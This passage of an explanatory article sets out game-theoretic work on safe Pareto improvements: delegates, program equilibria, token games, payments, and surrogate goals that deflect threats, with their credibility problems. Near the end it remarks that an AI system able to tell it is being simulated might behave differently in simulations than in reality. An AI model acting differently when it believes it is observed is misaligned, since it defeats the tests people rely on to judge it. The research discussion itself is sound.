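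The actions of two games can sometimes be paired in more than one way. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock gives the same game again. If every pairing were a correspondence, a delegate who plays Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that one of the pairings is a correspondence. They prove that if one pairing improves on the old outcomes, all of them do, so the principals don't need to know which one is the correspondence.

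To show that the two assumptions are consistent, they describe delegates who play from a book. The book has one page for each possible structure of a game without dominated actions, and each page recommends an action. A delegate removes the dominated actions from its game, finds the matching page and follows the recommendation. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions whatever the book recommends, even actions that lead to war.

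This works because the order in which the delegates remove strictly dominated actions never affects which actions are left. Order can matter for weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Extending the first assumption to these would produce contradictions in some games, because different orders of removal could lead to different predicted outcomes.

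### Why an SPI doesn't require agreement on a fair split

The parliaments could avoid war more directly by agreeing that both countries will defend and get 1 each. But like the coin toss in Chicken, this deal will fail if either parliament is confident of doing better without it.

The ability to make binding commitments doesn't remove this difficulty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld discuss folk theorems, which show that with suitable commitments, players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. But many outcomes meet this condition, and the players may be unable to settle on one unless they first agree on what would happen without a deal.

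A parliament considering the SPI can keep its own forecast. If it expects a payoff of 2 by default, it still expects 2 after the change, and if it expects war, its expected payoff rises from −3 to 1. The parties don't have to agree on a forecast. The Center on Long-Term Risk contrasts this with standard bargaining solutions, which require the parties to coordinate on some idea of a fair deal. The parties may still have to choose among several SPIs that benefit them to different degrees.

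An SPI also preserves any advantage that one side had by default. If Bobbesia's commission would have backed down, Bobbesia still gets 0. This requirement can rule out deals that look attractive. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might be equally likely to reach a result worth 4 to one principal and 0 to the other, or the reverse. Each principal then gets 2 on average. Always choosing another outcome, worth 3 to each, would raise both averages, but whichever principal would have got 4 would lose 1. No available outcome improves on 4 and 0 for one principal without hurting the other, so no SPI can give both an average of 3.

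### Why a surrogate goal counts as an SPI

Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal definition covers changes to the delegates' actions and payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines SPIs more broadly, as changes to the parties' whole strategies, and the Center on Long-Term Risk uses a similar definition. On this broader definition, an SPI is a rule f that replaces the strategies p that the parties would have used with new strategies f(p), such that every party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p in a stated range. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the range contains every way of playing the original game that fits their two assumptions. Both definitions compare the new strategies only with the old ones, so the parties may still have a better third option.

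In the running example, the threatener can make an original threat, a surrogate threat or no threat, and she carries out any threat that the target refuses. This table gives her payoff, then the target's payoff by his original values:

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original threat** | 50, −50 | −10, −100 |
| **Surrogate threat** | 50, −50 | −10, 0 |
| **No threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

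Once the target has a surrogate goal, he treats his payoff of 0 from refusing a surrogate threat as if it were −100. The choice between a surrogate threat and no threat therefore has the same structure as the earlier choice between an original threat and no threat. If both sides play the two games in the same way, the threatener makes a surrogate threat whenever she would have made an original one, and the target refuses it whenever he would have refused the original. Each outcome has the same payoffs as its counterpart, except that the target gets 0 instead of −100 when a threat is carried out.

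The SPI therefore includes her switch to the surrogate as well as his change of goals. If her payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat is −9.9 instead of −10, so that she has a reason to switch, the two games are no longer exactly isomorphic, because multiplying her payoffs of 50, −10 and 0 by a constant and adding another constant can't turn them into 50, −9.9 and 0. The Center calls a surrogate goal an approximate SPI.

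### Changes that one side can make alone

The target can adopt a surrogate goal by himself, relying on the threatener only to act in her own interest. The SPI in the Demand Game needs both countries to take part, because if only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could raise one and take 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one principal has to change its instructions.

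They illustrate this with two players who each send out a robot. The robots work better if they choose the same project, but the players prefer different projects. The robots also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can steal from it or refrain, and Robot 2 can guard it closely or leave it open. The payoffs below are from the 2021 version of the paper, with Player 1's listed first.

| | Guard, project 1 | Guard, project 2 | Open, project 1 | Open, project 2 |
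|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, project 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, project 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Refrain, project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Whatever Robot 2 does, Robot 1 does better by stealing, so Robot 2 guards the resource. The default outcome is therefore one of the four in the top left, depending on how the robots settle the choice of project.

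Player 1 can improve on this by forbidding her robot to steal. Robot 2 then does better by leaving the resource open, which moves play to the four outcomes in the bottom right. Each is better for both players than its counterpart in the top left. If both robots work on project 1, for example, the payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

But the robots might now choose projects differently. Player 1's payoffs in the bottom right are 3, 3, 2 and 5, which don't have the same structure as her original 2, 1, 1 and 4. Player 2 might fear that the robots will now settle on project 2, which gives him 3, when they would have settled on project 1 and given him 4. To prevent this, Player 1 also tells her robot to value the four new outcomes at 2, 1, 1 and 4. Player 2's payoffs are each 1 higher than before, so their structure is the same and he doesn't have to change anything.

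If only one player can commit, she may be tempted to take more. Player 1 could commit her robot to refrain and work on project 2. Robot 2's best reply would then give her 5 and Player 2 only 3, when he might have had 4 by default. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such a commitment makes sense in many cases, but only if the other side will then respond in the way that is best for it, and it might retaliate instead.

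Oesterheld and Conitzer point to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost nothing, but in experiments people often split the sum equally. Someone may retaliate because of a prior commitment, a sense of fairness or a wish to be known for resisting coercion. A unilateral SPI gives the other side no such reason to retaliate. They add that a reputation for accepting SPIs is useful, since an SPI leaves a player no worse off than the original game.

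### Programs that read each other

In the Demand Game, neither parliament will give up its army unless it knows the other will do the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution comes from the study of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

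Oesterheld and Conitzer add an instruction that lets a program have the delegate play a specified game. Each parliament can then submit a program that has its commission play the Claim and Yield game if the other parliament's program is identical, and that invades otherwise. A country that submits anything else faces an invasion and can do no better than defend and get 0. Under the SPI, neither country ever gets less than 0, so neither can gain by submitting a different program, however the commissions play.

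They prove more generally that any SPI can be the outcome of a program equilibrium, provided that each principal expects at least its minimax payoff by default. This is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a principal who responds as well as possible. In the equilibrium, the programs punish any principal who submits a different program by holding that principal to its minimax payoff.

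If each program ran the other to see what it would do, both might run forever. Programs can avoid this by checking only whether their code is identical, but then two programs that would behave in exactly the same way still punish each other if their code differs. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this check because it is the simplest scheme, and they mention several alternatives.

The same arrangement could work with people. The parliaments could give their commissioners contracts that refer to each other, so that Aliceland's commissioners are paid according to the new payoff table only if Bobbesia's have a matching contract. For software delegates, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. The principals could also sign a single contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

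### How hard it is to find an SPI

The Demand Game has an SPI because its dominated actions contain a less harmful copy of the game the commissions would play by default. Many games have no such copy. Plain Chicken, with only Dare and Swerve, has no dominated actions, so the principals could only relabel the outcomes it already has. Any relabelling that improved one outcome would make another worse.

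To look for an SPI under the two assumptions, the principals first remove the dominated actions, which is quick if they have the full payoff table. They then try to match the remaining actions with actions from the original game so that no matched outcome is worse for anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a match exists is NP-complete, even with two players, so a proposed match is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all large games. Their proof represents networks as payoff tables and shows that finding an SPI can be as hard as finding a copy of one network inside another.

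The difficulty of the search depends mostly on how many actions survive the first step. If the players have m actions in total and l of them survive, the search takes on the order of m^l steps. In the Demand Game, four of the eight actions survive, so the search takes about 4,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. The search also becomes fast for large games if the delegates can play a token game and the principals can attach any feasible result to its outcome.

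### Choosing a game for other people

In the original theory, principals instruct their own delegates. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) instead considers a principal who chooses which game other people will play. The principal might want to help one player, help all of them, or do something else. If the principal is certain to like the outcome of one game at least as much as that of another, the first game is a safe improvement on the second. It is a safe Pareto improvement if the principal judges outcomes by whether they are better for all the players.

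In one example, a friend of Alice and Bob chooses which version of Chicken they will play. The first version includes an extra dominated action, and the second is the same game without it. The third has the same structure as the second, but each payoff x becomes 2x + 4. Under the two earlier assumptions, Alice and Bob make corresponding choices in all three versions. Every payoff in the example is above −4, so 2x + 4 is always greater than x, and both players do better in the third version than in the first. The friend should therefore choose the third version, and doesn't need to guess who will swerve.

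The authors suggest applying this to mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules for auctions, votes and similar procedures. A set of rules may have several equilibria, and researchers often compare rules by their best or worst equilibrium. Where outcomes under two sets of rules correspond, a designer could instead compare each pair of outcomes.

The 2025 theory also allows weaker assumptions than isomorphism. Suppose two players each choose High or Low. Both get 8 if they both choose High and 7 if they both choose Low. If only one chooses High, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Now suppose the payoffs change so that High becomes more attractive to both players. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it plausible that a player who would have chosen High before will still choose it, while one who would have chosen Low might now choose either. The two games aren't isomorphic, but this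 assumption still limits which outcomes of the new game can correspond to each outcome of the old one.

If the principal can start from any assumptions of this kind, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single consistent way of playing in which the game does worse proves that it is not a safe improvement, and such a counterexample can be checked quickly. But no known fast method always finds a counterexample or rules one out.

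The problem becomes much easier under a set of assumptions proposed as natural. These include the two original assumptions, the one about High and Low, and the more questionable assumption that players always reach an equilibrium. For any given set of games, applying a few simple rules is enough to find every safe improvement that follows from these assumptions, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. One rule is chaining. Another, which the 2022 paper lacked, is that if two correspondences hold between the same pair of games, the outcome must satisfy both. The earlier search for an SPI remains hard because the principals can choose from an enormous number of games.

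### When delegates might treat matching games differently

Removing strictly dominated actions makes sense only if the delegates play once and can't make commitments of their own, though game theorists rarely question it. If the two commissions could bind themselves, they might agree to send only their leaders, which would give each country 1. Removing Claim, a dominated action, would rule out this deal. Repeated play causes a similar problem. Cooperating is dominated in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player who expects many more rounds may cooperate now so that the other player cooperates later.

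The assumptions can also be too weak to prove something that seems obvious. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that Aliceland has a second way to invade, with the same payoffs as the first whenever Bobbesia has an army. Aliceland then has three undominated actions but only two peaceful ones to match them with, so the proof fails. The proof would work again if we also assumed that delegates treat duplicate actions as one.

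The assumption about isomorphic games is more doubtful, because people respond to more than payoffs. Two games with identical payoff tables may have different Schelling points because their actions have different names. In the Demand Game, a commission that would hesitate to start a war might be bolder about sending its leader, even if its instructions give the two clashes the same payoff. Suppose Aliceland's commission would have invaded and Bobbesia's would have defended, but Bobbesia's commission now claims the desert too. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, so the change wasn't safe. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the same doubt when they worry that a language model may give in less often if it recognises a surrogate threat.

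Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the game. Two games with the same payoffs but different contexts would then not be isomorphic, and the assumption wouldn't apply unless the principals could carry the context over as well. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the principals can rely on it in fewer games.

Delegates who choose at random raise another difficulty. Suppose each commission would invade with probability 1/4 in the original game and claim with probability 1/4 in the new one, choosing independently in each game. Aliceland might then lose the desert in the new game when it would have won it in the original. The definition requires the improvement to be certain, and here it would not be. Each country's average payoff would still rise, because matching outcomes would have the same probabilities in both games.

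In this example, if the commissions do play the new game differently, that can change who gets the desert, but it can't cause a war. Without armies, the two countries' payoffs add up to 2 whatever the commissions do. By default they add up to 2 if there is peace and −6 if there is war. A parliament that expects to win the desert by default may still refuse the new instructions for fear of losing it.

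## Which commitments make a safe improvement possible

In the Demand Game, each parliament has to be sure that the other country's commission will treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. The parliaments might be able to inspect the code if the commissions were software, but they can't inspect the minds of commissioners, or of people who bargain on their own behalf. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines what players can achieve with commitments that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to send an army. This rules out promises to dislike something. Courts can enforce promises that they can check, and the fear of a bad reputation can also make players keep them. Players can keep such promises themselves, so they no longer need delegates.

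### Giving up actions

The simplest checkable commitment is a promise not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob, who isn't a lawyer. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Loopholes help Alice whatever Bob does, so by default she uses them and he insists on a simple contract.

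Alice could promise their friends that she won't use loopholes. If their disapproval would hurt her more than using the loopholes would help her, Bob could then accept a flexible contract. Alice and Bob would each get exactly 1 more than before, whatever they demand, so their incentives when choosing demands would stay the same.

With the published payoffs, though, once Alice has given up loopholes, Bob gets the same from a simple contract as from a flexible one, so strict dominance doesn't rule out his still insisting on a simple one. If he does, Alice gets 1 less than she would have by default. The example works only if Bob at least slightly prefers a flexible contract.

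Giving up actions doesn't change the payoffs of the actions that remain, so it produces a safe improvement only if the remaining game is already a better copy of the original. This is why disarmament alone fails in both the Demand Game and the running example. In the running example, if the threatener gave up the original threat and kept only the surrogate threat, a target with unchanged values would refuse.

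Suitable promises can also be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has any SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even if only one player gives up actions. Checking a single proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, and no known method for that is guaranteed to be fast.

### Token games

In a token game, the players announce moves that mean nothing in themselves, having committed in advance to act on the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the part that neither owned before, and it can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated choice, because a country that does so alone faces international outrage. By default, then, the countries play this game:

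| | Announce | Send navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Send navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get 5, they can't agree on an outcome, because no outcome or lottery gives both of them more than 3.5. They can instead write "announce" or "navy" on pieces of paper, turn them over together, and give each other these payoffs:

| | Token announce | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
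| **Token announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the structure is unchanged and no payoff has fallen. A country that was right to expect 5 still gets 5, and the other gets 2 instead of 0.

The countries have to produce these payoffs with real actions. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that chooses which country sends its navy, and picks one of them with probability two thirds, is therefore worth 5 to that country and 2 to the other. The countries can hold the lottery with a public coin toss or by combining random digits that each submits, so anyone can check that they followed the result.

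A lottery guarantees its payoffs only on average, so a country that would have had 5 for certain may end up with −1. The longer 2025 version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers token games in which each result leads to one fixed outcome. These games guarantee their payoffs exactly but can produce far fewer payoff combinations.

War is also still possible in the token game. If both countries write "navy", they toss a coin to decide between joint control and a real war. The toss is worth −4 to each country on average. They can't remove the war, because writing "navy" would then be less risky and both countries would have more reason to do it.

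This need to preserve the structure limits where token games can help. Each player's new payoffs must lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. An outcome that is already Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain unless someone else loses, must keep the same payoffs. If two possible default outcomes with different payoffs are both Pareto optimal, they fix two points on each player's line, and the only line through both leaves every payoff unchanged. The Demand Game has three such outcomes because every peaceful result gives the two countries a total of 2, so no token game can make war less harmful there without making some other outcome worse.

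A two-player game always has a token SPI if none of its possible default outcomes is Pareto optimal, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming. Both players have to take part, since one player can't usefully promise to act on a token game that the other isn't playing.

### Acting on what the players would have done

The restriction to straight lines no longer applies if the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then commit to replace particular outcomes and leave the rest alone. In the seaway dispute, they could replace war with joint control, which raises both payoffs from −10 to 2. If all players can make such commitments, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome isn't Pareto optimal. The proof doesn't assume that people play matching games in matching ways.

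The hard part is revealing the default. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* suggests that a player might be known to copy a public figure or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. The players must also be unable to change the default by the time they commit. A country that knew war would turn into joint control would want its default to be sending the navy, and if it could still switch to that, the other country might no longer get the payoff of 5 it expected.

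One player can sometimes make such a commitment alone. In the game with the two robots, Player 1 could promise, without changing her robot's payoffs, that it will not steal and will work on whichever project it would have chosen by default. But finding such one-sided commitments is NP-hard, even with two players.

Under a concession-equivalent policy, the target similarly promises to respond to a surrogate threat as he would have responded to the original. Someone who sees him refuse a surrogate threat can't tell whether he has kept this promise without knowing whether he would have refused the original.

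### Paying each other and burning utility

Token games can do more if the players can also commit to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this with Chicken with Concede, the version of Chicken in which Player 2 has a dominated third action. If Player 1 dares and Player 2 concedes, they get 8 and 0, a higher total than any default outcome provides. The players can use this total to turn each default payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

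| Moves announced | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

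A player who correctly expected a payoff of 5 loses nothing. If both players would otherwise have played the random equilibrium, each player's average payoff rises from 2.67 to about 3.83.

The players could also avoid the remaining risk of a crash. If both announce Dare, they could swerve and each destroy something worth 5 to them, which would still leave each with −2. Burning utility in this way makes no further SPIs possible once payments are possible, but it might be a better way to deliver the same payoffs if a real crash would hurt bystanders.

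Burning matters more if the players can't pay each other. In Chicken with Concede, the outcome worth 1 to Player 1 and 5 to Player 2 is Pareto optimal, so it must stay the same. Some of Player 1's other default payoffs are above 1 and some are below, so no straight-line transformation of his payoffs can keep 1 fixed and raise any of the others without lowering some. He must therefore still get −9 when both announce Dare. Without burning, only a guaranteed crash gives him that, and it also gives Player 2 −9, so no token SPI exists.

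If Player 1 can burn utility, the players can crash with probability two thirds, which is worth −5 to each, and he can then burn 4. Player 2's other payoffs below 5 can also rise, through lotteries that include Concede. She gains, while he does as well as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with two players, whenever burning makes possible an SPI that a token game alone could not provide, only one player can benefit.

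Payments can even produce an SPI in a game without dominated actions. Suppose we remove Concede and raise Player 1's payoff from 5 to 6 when he dares and Player 2 swerves. The payoffs for that outcome now total 7, while those for the reverse outcome total 6. If the tokens show that Player 2 would have dared and Player 1 swerved, the players can do the opposite and Player 1 can pay 4. Player 2 gets 5, as before, and Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. Player 1's payoff can also rise from 3 to 3.6 for a mutual swerve and from −9 to −6 for mutual daring. Player 2's payoffs stay the same.

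### Selling a claim on the crash

In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players don't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outsider. The players commit to swerve whatever moves they announce, and to make payments that give each of them the payoff those moves would have brought. If only one announces Dare, the other pays that player 2, which leaves them with 5 and 1. If both announce Dare, they still swerve, but each pays 12 to whoever holds a security that the players sold in advance, and so ends up with the crash payoff of −9.

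The security pays 24 if both announce Dare and nothing otherwise. A buyer who expects the random equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6, should value it at 24 × (1/6)² = 2/3. The players split this sum equally whatever happens afterwards, so each gains 1/3 and the structure of the game doesn't change. Their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get in Chicken. The players can't keep the 24 themselves, because they would then lose less by announcing Dare.

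This is the reverse of insurance, since the players receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out when things go badly. Only the buyer has to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. If no buyer will make an estimate, two separate groups of players could swap their securities.

The scheme could provide an SPI in almost any game where the total payoff isn't constant, but it requires three further assumptions. The players must not make any other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer, who profits from a clash, must have no way to provoke one. And the players must not learn anything about each other from the price, which an escrow agent could keep secret until after they have played.

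### What payments and joint commitments assume

The results on payments assume that one player can transfer any amount of utility to another without loss. In Chicken with Concede, suppose a tenth of every payment is lost in transfer. To give Player 2 the promised 3, Player 1 has to pay 3.33, which leaves him with 4.67. He could have had 5 by default, so the agreement is no longer safe. A more modest agreement would still work, but in some cases there is no obvious payment to use. For example, a player who fears for his life may have nothing to transfer that matters to him as much as his life.

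The agreements must also bind the players when both would rather ignore them. After both announce Dare in Chicken with Concede, their agreement requires a 5/12 chance of a crash, though both would prefer to swerve. Parties to an ordinary contract can usually cancel it by mutual consent. If the players expect to cancel theirs, announcing Dare becomes less risky and the token game no longer has the structure of the original. An outside buyer would help, because the buyer has no reason to waive the payment.

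### Token games and the simplest threats

Because of these limits, no token game can provide an SPI in the running example, even with burning and payments. The threatener gets 50 and the target gets −50 if he gives in, and both get 0 if she makes no threat. Both outcomes total 0, the highest total available, so neither can change. This fixes two points on each player's line, so every other payoff must stay the same too, including the −100 from an executed threat.

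A surrogate goal avoids this problem because only the payoffs the target acts on have to keep their structure, while his real losses can change. So in the simplest kind of threat, the commitments that are easier to check can't replace a change of goals.

The result depends on the demand being a pure transfer. Suppose the target loses 60 by giving in but the threatener gains only 50, perhaps because the target has to sell property in a hurry. A token game with payments can save the wasted 10 and reduce all the target's losses by a sixth. He then loses 50 by giving in and about 83 if the threat is carried out, which is still far from 0. If the threatener gains more from the concession than the target loses, only she can benefit from the token game.

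Selling a security would work in the original example. An executed threat costs the two parties 110 in total, so a buyer who puts the probability of one at 0.6 would pay 66 for a claim on that amount. Nobody would carry out the threat, but the target would have to pay the buyer 100 whenever he refused a token threat. And if the two parties split the 66 equally, the threatener's expected gain would rise from 14 to 47.

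### How often random games have an SPI

To compare the commitments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 actions, or 350,000 in all. They drew each payoff independently from between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of games with an SPI. A "fixed agreement" is a promise to accept one outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome. "Changed goals" are Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions to delegates.

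| Commitment | SPI exists | Both players can gain | SPI exists, stronger dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1 | 10.1 | 13.8 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6 | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 13.3 | 51.6 |
| Changed goals | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Changed goals with duplicate actions | 7.4 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
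| Changed goals with payments | 12.1 | 12.1 | 18.1 |

Token games with payments make an SPI possible in far more games than any other commitment, but 71% of these SPIs can benefit only one player. Both players can gain in 13.3% of games under token games with payments, compared with 12.1% under changed goals with payments. The average increase in the players' combined payoff is also larger for token games with payments, at 0.151, than for token games alone, at 0.046.

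The last column uses a stronger assumption, that sensible players avoid an action if some random mixture of other actions is always better, even if no single action is. This leaves fewer default outcomes to improve on, and the number of games with an SPI rises by between 11% and 54%, depending on the commitment. A rise isn't guaranteed, because the stronger assumption can also rule out the only outcomes that had room for improvement.

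These percentages don't estimate how often people could make threats safe. In a game with independent random payoffs, two outcomes almost never tie for the highest total payoff. A threat to extract money produces that tie whenever the money is worth the same to both sides, and the tie is why token games fail in the running example. Many of the random games also lack the problem that SPIs are meant to solve. In about five sixths of the games where a plain token game provides an SPI, a fixed agreement would have done so too, so the players had no need to preserve the structure of their dispute. The percentages also depend on the sizes of the games, because larger random games are less likely to have dominated actions to remove.

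The experiment is more informative about how hard it is to choose between SPIs. In Chicken with Concede, the players could raise every payoff by 1 instead of using 0.5v + 2.5. A player who expects to dare while the other swerves would prefer this because it gives 6 instead of 5, but a player who expects to swerve while the other dares would get 2 instead of 3. The players could also raise all of Player 1's payoffs by 2 and leave Player 2's unchanged, or do the reverse, and payments make such redistribution easy.

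Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often two players would prefer different safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), assuming that both consider every remaining default outcome equally likely. Among games where both could gain, the players preferred different SPIs in 39% of cases with token games alone and 63% with token games and payments. With changed goals, they disagreed in 3% of cases without payments and 61% with them. When they disagreed, a player who accepted the other's preferred SPI got, on average, 15% of their own maximum gain with token games alone and 9% with token games and payments. With changed goals, the average was 46% without payments and 7% with them.

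A compromise would leave both much better off than that. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the highest product of the two gains, each player would on average get 62% of their maximum gain from token games with payments, and 54% from changed goals with payments. But these figures assume each player knows how much the other values every SPI. In a real dispute, those values depend on what each side privately expects to happen by default.

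## Whether threateners would believe in the surrogate and aim at it

In the simplest kind of threat, promises that others can check by observation can't replace a change of goals, so the target has to rely on something the threatener can't observe directly. For a surrogate goal to deflect the threat, the target must give in to surrogate threats as often as he would have given in to the original ones, and the threatener must believe that he will. She must also prefer the surrogate threat, given what she would lose by carrying out each one.

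A target can meet one of these requirements and fail another. As Baumann points out, the threatener chooses her threat based on what she believes about the target's goals, whether or not she is right. The table shows this for the running example, assuming that she would lose 10 by carrying out either threat and that she threatens the surrogate goal if she is sure it is real. The target's losses are measured by his original values.

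| | She believes in the surrogate | She doesn't believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| **The surrogate is real** | Surrogate threat: she gains 14, he loses 20 | Original threat: she gains 14, he loses 80 |
| **He is pretending** | Surrogate threat: she loses 10, he loses nothing | Original threat: she gains 14, he loses 80 |

Believing the target leaves the threatener 24 worse off than making the original threat if she is wrong, and no better off if she is right. So when the two threats cost her the same, the slightest doubt is enough to make her choose the original.

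### Why ordinary conduct is weak evidence

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann argues that a surrogate goal is harder to believe in than other goals, even leaving aside how odd it would seem in a person. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. If someone often goes out of his way to avoid death, they conclude that he wants to live. But a good surrogate goal leaves ordinary conduct unchanged, because the target shouldn't waste resources on it, so observers see plenty of evidence for the original goal and none for the surrogate. Baumann concludes that if conduct is the main evidence of values, a surrogate can't be both credible and free of side effects.

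Both of his suggestions for keeping a surrogate out of the way have this problem. If platinum spheres never occur naturally, the target never has a chance to prevent one. If the surrogate is dormant until someone makes a threat, then before that the target behaves the same way with or without it, so nothing he does should change the threatener's mind.

The target's record of responding to surrogate threats is better evidence of whether his surrogate is real. Suppose threateners put the probability that it is real at 0.9, and a pretender would always refuse. If the target gives in even once, they can be sure that it is real. If he refuses, they can't be sure either way, because a target with a real surrogate also refuses 60% of the time. Their estimate falls to 0.84 after one refusal, 0.76 after two and 0.66 after three. A target with a real surrogate has a 22% chance of refusing three times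 in a row. A pretender could avoid suspicion by giving in 40% of the time, but threats against his surrogate would then succeed as often as threats against a real one, and he would lose 50 each time.

People also infer goals from what is normal in a population. In Baumann's example, someone in a fight assumes that a punch in the face will work because everybody dislikes being punched. If the opponent claims to mind a light tap on the chest even more, nobody will believe him. Baumann thinks that one person can't introduce a surrogate alone in such cases. Much of the population would have to adopt it and react accordingly, which may be very hard to coordinate. He suggests that this partly explains why surrogate goals are so rare. Developers of AI systems may find coordination easier, since they could give the same surrogate to every copy of a system.

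### Motives to hide the surrogate or refuse

Baumann thinks that a target who has changed his goals has strong reasons to keep the change secret, because people who learn that he dreads platinum spheres may threaten to make one. This motive is weaker than it seems in the running example, because the target minds the sphere and death equally, so secrecy doesn't help him if the threatener would go back to death threats. Secrecy does help if he minds the sphere more than death, or if some people would threaten to make a sphere but would never threaten to kill. Such people may well exist, since death threats are illegal.

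A target who keeps his original values and adopts a concession-equivalent policy has no such reason for secrecy, because by his values, being believed reduces his loss from 80 to 20. But he would lose nothing by refusing a surrogate threat, so the threatener needs to know what would make him follow his policy.

She may also need to know when he adopted the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal stands to lose from surrogate threats when it decides how hard to bargain. If it decides before adopting the goal, knowing that threats will later target the surrogate, it has nothing at stake and may choose to refuse more often. It could then treat both kinds of threat alike and still give in less often than it would have without a surrogate.

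### Ways to make a surrogate believable

Baumann suggests that the target announce the change before making it, while he still wants people to know. This avoids the motive for secrecy he would have afterwards, but someone only pretending to change could make the same announcement. It would help most if the threatener, or someone she trusts, could then watch him make the change.

An AI system could have a surrogate goal from the start, so there would be no earlier version whose conduct seemed to contradict it. The developer could announce the goal before the system exists, and the goal would precede any bargaining commitments the system might make. The developer would still have to define the goal and show that the system has it. A reader's comment on *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a system that learns its goals from human preferences would have to learn the surrogate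 from fake preferences, unless its designers understood its representation of the world well enough to specify the goal directly.

Baumann is more hopeful about inspecting the AI system. He thinks credibility may stop being a problem if threateners can simulate the system faithfully, or if developers build systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. A threatener with a simulation could count how often the system gives in to each kind of threat, but she would need many trials if its choices are partly random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between giving in 40% and 36% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 2,300 trials for each kind of threat. With only 20 trials, the number that Oesterheld and colleagues ran per scenario in their tests on language models, a system that gives in 40% of the time could easily appear to do so anywhere between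 20% and 60% of the time.

The simulation must also be of the system the threatener will actually face, and that system must not be able to tell that it is being simulated. If it could, it might give in only in simulations, where it loses nothing by doing so.

If the target's goals were transparent, a threatener could check for the surrogate directly. Whether this would be enough is an open question, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. For some other safe Pareto improvements, each party needs precise evidence of how the other would have bargained in different circumstances, such as if the first party had refused to take part. A developer might avoid this by giving an AI system a surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it, because others would then only have to verify the change of goal. Full delegation matters because a principal who could overrule the system would lose nothing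 by refusing a surrogate threat.

The target could also visibly spend resources on the surrogate goal. Baumann notes that this trades some of the surrogate's benefit for credibility. In the running example, the trade is bad if the target expects only one threat. Being believed saves a pretender 80, because he can refuse the surrogate threat and lose nothing, but it saves a target with a real surrogate only 60. A display large enough to deter pretenders would therefore use up more than a real surrogate saves.

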